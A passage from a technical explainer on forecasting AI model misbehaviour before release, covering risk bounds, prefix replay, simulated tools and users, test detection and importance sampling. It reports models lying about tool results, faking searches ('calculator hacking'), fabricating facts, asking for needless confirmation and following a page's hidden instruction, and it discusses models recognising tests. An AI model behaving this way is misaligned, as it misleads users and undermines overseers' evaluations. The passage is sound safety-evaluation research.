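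The theorem also doesn't show that the new model is safer than the base model, because the budget uses the base model's probabilities in the new model's conversations. Those conversations can differ from the ones the base model would have had. For example, if the new model refuses a request that the base model would have answered, the attacker may try something else.

In the attack experiments, the software always chose the most probable token, so every *Q* is 0 or 1. If the new model is safe at a training position but unsafe at the matching position in a conversation, *Q* changes from 0 to 1, and no finite slack factor can account for that change.

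### A wider class gives a weaker bound

In the web agent example, the guarantee weakens as we assume less about the environment. The upper bound on the agent's risk is 0.039 if the page appears in at most 2 per cent of runs and never before turn 1. It rises to 0.988 if we know only that the failure probability never exceeds 0.2.

We can also bound the risk in every environment that is sufficiently similar to a tested one. If no transcript is more than *c* times as likely in the new environment as in the tested one, the risk is at most *c* times the tested risk, because the risk is the total probability of the transcripts that contain a failure. For example, if the page appears in 2 per cent of runs in the tested environment and 10 per cent in the new one, some transcripts become five times as likely. The bound is then 5 × 0.039 ≈ 0.196, compared with a true risk of 0.116. If the page never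 appears in the tested environment but can appear in the new one, no finite *c* works.

Small differences at each message quickly make this bound useless. If each message from the environment can be up to 1.1 times as likely as in the test, *c* is 6.7 after 20 messages. If each can be up to 1.5 times as likely, *c* is about 3,300.

A developer can narrow the class of environments by changing the harness. Suppose a filter lets the page through in at most 2 per cent of runs, even when the environment sends it in every run. The risk is then at most 0.039, however common the page is. But the 2 per cent limit must also hold for pages that attackers write to get past the filter.

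## Where does the environment come from when trajectory risk is estimated?

Estimating trajectory risk requires actual messages from users and tools, whereas bounding it requires only an assumption about the environment. A tester can get these messages from live runs, recorded conversations or a simulator, and the choice determines which probability measure over transcripts the tester samples from.

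### What each source samples from

| Source | Who writes the model's turns | Who writes everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Live runs of the new model | The new model | Real users and tools |
| Logs of the old model | The old model | Real users and tools |
| Prefix replay | The old model, then the new model for the next reply | Real users and tools up to the cut |
| Full simulation | The new model | A simulator |

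Only live runs sample from the joint measure of the new model and its real environment, but any failure in a live run does real damage, and a model has no users before its release. Logs of the old model come from the real environment but were sampled with the old model's kernel. A simulator lets the tester run the new model for any number of turns, but it replaces the environment kernel ρ with an approximation.

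Prefix replay keeps the start of a recorded conversation and lets the new model write the next reply. Let *d*_Y(*h*) be the share of recorded histories that equal *h* when the old model Y was in use. Let π_X(*A* | *h*) be the probability that the new model X gives a reply with property *A*. Replay estimates the first of these sums, while the rate after release is the second:

$$r(X \to Y) = \sum_h d_Y(h)\, \pi_X(A \mid h), \qquad r(X) = \sum_h d_X(h)\, \pi_X(A \mid h).$$

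Both sums use the new model's kernel, so they differ only in the histories. In the web-browsing example, suppose the old agent opens the page with the hidden instruction before turn 2 in 2 per cent of runs, and the new agent, which follows more links, does so in 10 per cent. At each turn, both agents fail with probability 0.001 if the page is not in the history and 0.2 if it is. Every run lasts 20 turns, even if the agent fails earlier. The page is then in the history at 1.9 per cent of the old agent's turns and 9.5 per cent of the new agent's. Replay measures the new model's replies to the old agent's histories, so it gives a failure rate of 0.981 × 0.001 + 0.019 × 0.2 = 0.0048 per turn. The real rate is 0.905 × 0.001 + 0.095 × 0.2 = 0.0199, about four times as high.

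### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has tested prefix replay on a large scale under the name Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
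3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a language model grade each reply for each tracked behaviour, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded business customers, API traffic, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates don't cover these uses. They tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine other behaviours that were mostly kinds of misalignment, such as lying about tool results.

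They compared the replay forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour. That test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

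Part of that gap comes from the extremism category. Challenging Prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. These ties account for three of its six misses. Without extremism, replay scores nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts scores seven out of ten.

### Forecasts of exact rates

The researchers registered their hypotheses for GPT-5.4 in advance. They expected replay to forecast the rate of each behaviour better than assuming the rate was unchanged from GPT-5.2. The results did not support this. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66).

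The researchers also expected replay to beat rates calculated from Challenging Prompts, and it did so for six of nine behaviours (*p* = 0.047). They do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts figures after seeing the outcomes. They registered a first set of forecasts before the release, and it supported neither hypothesis. The published analysis uses a second set, made with improved replay software and frozen after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

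The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, and using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been more accurate.

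Replay did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption of no change on eight of them. This comparison favours replay, because a forecast of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on every behaviour selected this way. Before release, a developer doesn't know which behaviours will change.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. It also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

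The audit for unknown misbehaviour has had one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulated release of that model. But the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is little evidence about how well the audit finds rare misbehaviour.

### Prefix mismatch and environment mismatch

In this study, a reply is everything the model does before it next addresses the user. It can contain several turns as we have defined them, with search results or other tool output between them. Replay therefore needs an environment to supply the tool output, even though no user writes anything after the cut.

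To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4. Let *a* be the rate when it replies to GPT-5.2's recorded histories, which is the forecast. Let *b* be the rate when the replay software gives it histories from its own deployment, and let *c* be the rate measured in that deployment. Then

$$\frac{a}{c} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{b}{c}.$$

The ratio *a*/*b* measures prefix mismatch, because *a* and *b* differ only in their histories. The ratio *b*/*c* measures environment mismatch, because *b* and *c* share the same model and source of histories, but the replay software and its tools differ from the real ones. If prefix mismatch halves the rate and environment mismatch doubles it, the two cancel and the forecast is exactly right.

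Environment mismatch was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was sampling software that differed from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since fixed. We count sampling software as part of the model kernel, so some of this error is in the model's probabilities rather than its environment.

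Measuring the rate *b* requires conversations with the new model, so a developer can calculate this split only after release. Before release, the developer can look for environment mismatch by replaying the old model on its own histories and comparing the result with the old model's measured rate.

Prefix mismatch was modest here, perhaps because successive GPT-5 models are used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues caution against expecting the same after a large change in a model's capabilities. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week within a release than between successive releases, although changes to the system prompt complicate this comparison. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

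All these forecasts are rates per reply, which don't determine how many conversations contain a failure. Williams and colleagues call the method a "single-turn approximation" and say that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates of these rates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

### Simulated tools for a coding agent

Environment mismatch is harder to avoid with coding agents, because a single reply may involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 recorded runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees. GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the agent, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

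They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original run, so that it can answer an identical tool call with the recorded result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands that don't need a network;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

A separate judge based on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation of a run over a simulated one. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time without the aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

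This shows that the simulated runs looked realistic to one judge, which was based on the same model as the simulator and might miss the same errors. The judge may also accept a plausible response that is wrong, such as an ordinary list of files when the real folder contained something that would have changed the agent's next command. In a second check, which compared behaviour directly, GPT-5.4 itself ran with simulated tools, and its rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched those in the real runs, within the margin of error.

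### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

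*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models and 19 behaviours, found that 95 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a similar rate to its real deployment. The old conversations can't have contained GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, but replay can reveal it because the new model writes the final reply.

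Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains few histories in which an agent works through a long task.

### Language models as environments

A language model can also simulate the environment from start to finish. Researchers call such a simulator a language world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents one trained to imitate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones.

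*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks. Each model saw the history of a run and one further action, and had to predict the environment's response. The researchers obtained the actual response by executing the action. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 49.6 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.1 per cent. Qwen-AgentWorld scored 14.5 per cent.

The 20 models scored 43.5 per cent on average when the action changed nothing and 5.1 per cent when it changed something it did not name, as when deleting a customer's record also cancels that customer's orders. Every model also did worse when the answer depended on an event more than 40 turns earlier. Most tasks with indirect effects came from long artificial runs, so it is hard to separate the difficulty of indirect effects from that of distant events. The researchers built each task to test a particular skill, so these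 scores are not the share of messages a simulator would get right in an ordinary run.

An error in one message can make every later message wrong too. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent completed 93 per cent of tasks in the real game and 97 per cent in a version simulated by a prompted language model. When the researchers repeated the actions from the simulated runs in the real game, only 3 per cent succeeded. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The simulator reported that the object was in place and kept its later messages consistent with this false report, so the agent seemed to have finished the task.

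The 3 per cent measures how often the simulator accepted plans that the game would reject. It is not the agent's real success rate, because an agent in the real game would have seen the error and could have tried another command. Long and colleagues also built a simulator that consults rules and examples taken from recorded runs and keeps a separate record of the current state. With this simulator, the agent completed 88 per cent of tasks in the simulation, and 85 per cent succeeded when repeated in the real game. The improvement was smaller in a science game, from 45 to 60 per cent.

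A simulator can also block actions that the real environment would allow. Saban and colleagues note that *EnvSimBench* (2026), another benchmark, covers cases in which the simulator does this by inventing a rule. If a tester is estimating how often an agent deletes files, a simulator that wrongly refuses the delete command would make the estimate too low, and one that ignores a real permission check would make it too high.

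### Language models as users

Researchers can compare simulated users with people doing the same tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people act as customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

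Human customers made the agent's job harder than simulated ones did. People wrote short messages in 29.0 per cent of turns, compared with 1.0 per cent for GPT-4o as the customer. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and quietly try something else when the agent made a mistake. Rewriting one simulator's prompt to correct these habits improved some of them, but the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

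*AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar difference for people searching for information. Simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users 12.8, and no prompt the researchers tried stopped a classifier from telling simulated users from real ones. Training a model specifically to simulate users helps, but *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) finds a 28.2 per cent gap in naturalness between its best simulator and real conversations.

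The choice of simulator also changes the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

They also compared simulated customers with people in the United States. On tasks that the agent had never completed in five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks that it had completed in three of the five runs, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with people. Part of the first gap could arise by chance even with a perfect simulator, because an agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time. But chance can't easily explain why the agent did much worse with people on the second group of tasks.

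The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator also matched the second group less well. A simulator that imitates one kind of user therefore can't substitute for the environment kernel of a product with many kinds of users.

A simulator that matches people only on average can misestimate risk. Suppose 90 per cent of real customers stay after a helpful reply and 10 per cent after an unhelpful one, and both kinds of reply are equally common. A simulator in which 50 per cent stay after either reply has the right average but hides the effect of the agent's behaviour. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) therefore requires that, given a history from a real conversation, the simulated customer's next decision have the same distribution as the real customer's.

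This amounts to checking the environment kernel at recorded histories, as far as decisions are concerned. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by giving the simulator the start of a real conversation in which the model has disagreed with the user. The method is prefix replay with the roles reversed, and it shares the limitation that a new model may lead users into histories that the recordings don't contain.

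### Telling a test from real use

A model has the same kernel in a test and after release, so if it behaves differently, the histories must differ in some way that affects it. Suppose a model fails with probability 0.02 after histories that look like real use and 0.001 after histories that look like a test. A tester who uses only histories that look like a test will measure 0.001, no matter how many replies they sample.

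Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of replayed ones as evaluations. For traditional evaluations, the figure was 98.9 to 100 per cent. In its reasoning, it often cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

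*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also distinguishes being able to recognise a test when asked from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested for alignment in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, 0.007 per cent of replayed ones and 26.8 per cent of tests for scheming. The AISI study adds that some tasks may look like tests wherever they appear, because models are probably not yet used for anything with such high stakes. More realistic software wouldn't remove that clue.

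A model might still be able to tell real conversations from replayed ones, despite the similar rates for the two. The judge had to recognise evaluations in general and was not asked to compare a real conversation with a replay. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations. When a developer tests a new model before release, the earlier replies come from its predecessor, and the new model might notice that it would not have written them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) collects new test runs from each model it studies, partly to avoid bias from transcripts that another model wrote.

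### Importance sampling over several turns

Replay and simulation both need huge samples to find rare failures. For single replies, Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling. They add a vector to the original model's internal activations to make an altered model *q* that fails more often, then sample replies from *q*. To correct for the extra failures, they weight each failing reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under *q*. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

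They propose extending the method to conversations but have not tested this. The altered model would talk to a simulated user for *T* turns, and the tester would repeat this *N* times. The estimate of trajectory risk is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j F_j, \qquad W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{q(y_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Here *F*ⱼ is 1 if conversation *j* contains a failure and 0 otherwise. The simulated user's factors cancel, as in any comparison of two models in the same environment. The estimate is right on average for the original model talking to the simulated user, provided *q* can produce every reply that the original model can.

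The difficulty is the variance of the weights. Each *w*ₜ has an average of 1 under *q*. Suppose its second moment, the average of its square, is 1.5 after every history. To find the second moment of the product, average over the last turn first, with everything before it fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}[W^2] = \mathbb{E}\left[w_1^2 \cdots w_{T-1}^2\; \mathbb{E}[w_T^2 \mid h_T]\right] = 1.5\; \mathbb{E}[w_1^2 \cdots w_{T-1}^2] = \cdots = 1.5^T.$$

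The weight's variance is its second moment minus 1, so it rises from 0.5 for one turn to about 3,300 for 20 turns. To estimate the average weight with a standard error of 0.1, a tester needs 50 samples for one turn and about 330,000 for 20 turns.

For example, suppose each reply is either careful or careless, and the original model is careless a third of the time and the altered model two-thirds of the time. A careful reply then has weight (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and a careless one has weight 1/2, so the weight's second moment is 1.5 per reply. After 20 turns, a typical conversation with the altered model has 13 careless replies and seven careful ones, so its weight is 2⁷/2¹³ = 1/64. About two-thirds of the total weight comes from the 0.4 per cent of conversations with at least 13 careful replies. A tester who runs 100 conversations will probably see none of these.

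The variance of the risk estimate can be much lower than that of the weights, because only failed conversations contribute to it. If all of them have similar small weights, the estimate can be precise. But if failure depends only on the first reply, the other 19 factors add noise that multiplies the second moment by 1.5¹⁹, or about 2,200. The tester can leave out these factors, and any others that come after a failure, because they average to 1. The tester can also use the altered model for only a few turns and the original for the rest. With two altered turns, the second moment is 1.5² = 2.25, but failures become more common only if those turns lead to them.

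The same weights could in principle turn the old model's logs into an estimate of the new model's trajectory risk. The old model replaces *q* and real users replace the simulator, so the estimate needs no model of the user. But two separately trained models can differ at every token. If the weights' second moment is 1.01 per token, it reaches about 145 for a 500-token reply. Prefix replay avoids these weights by sampling a new reply, but the histories still come from the old model.

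Drawing more samples from a simulated user doesn't remove the simulator's errors, just as more runs in the wrong test environment didn't help with the web agent. Correcting those errors would require the ratio of the real environment's probabilities to the simulator's, which nobody can compute for human users.

Small errors can also add up. If the simulator's distribution for each message is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the real one, the risk after 20 messages can be wrong by up to 0.2, as with two programs that compute slightly different token probabilities. The altered model also makes the simulator harder to check. Because this model produces more harmful replies than the original, the simulator has to predict how people respond to messages that few real users have received.
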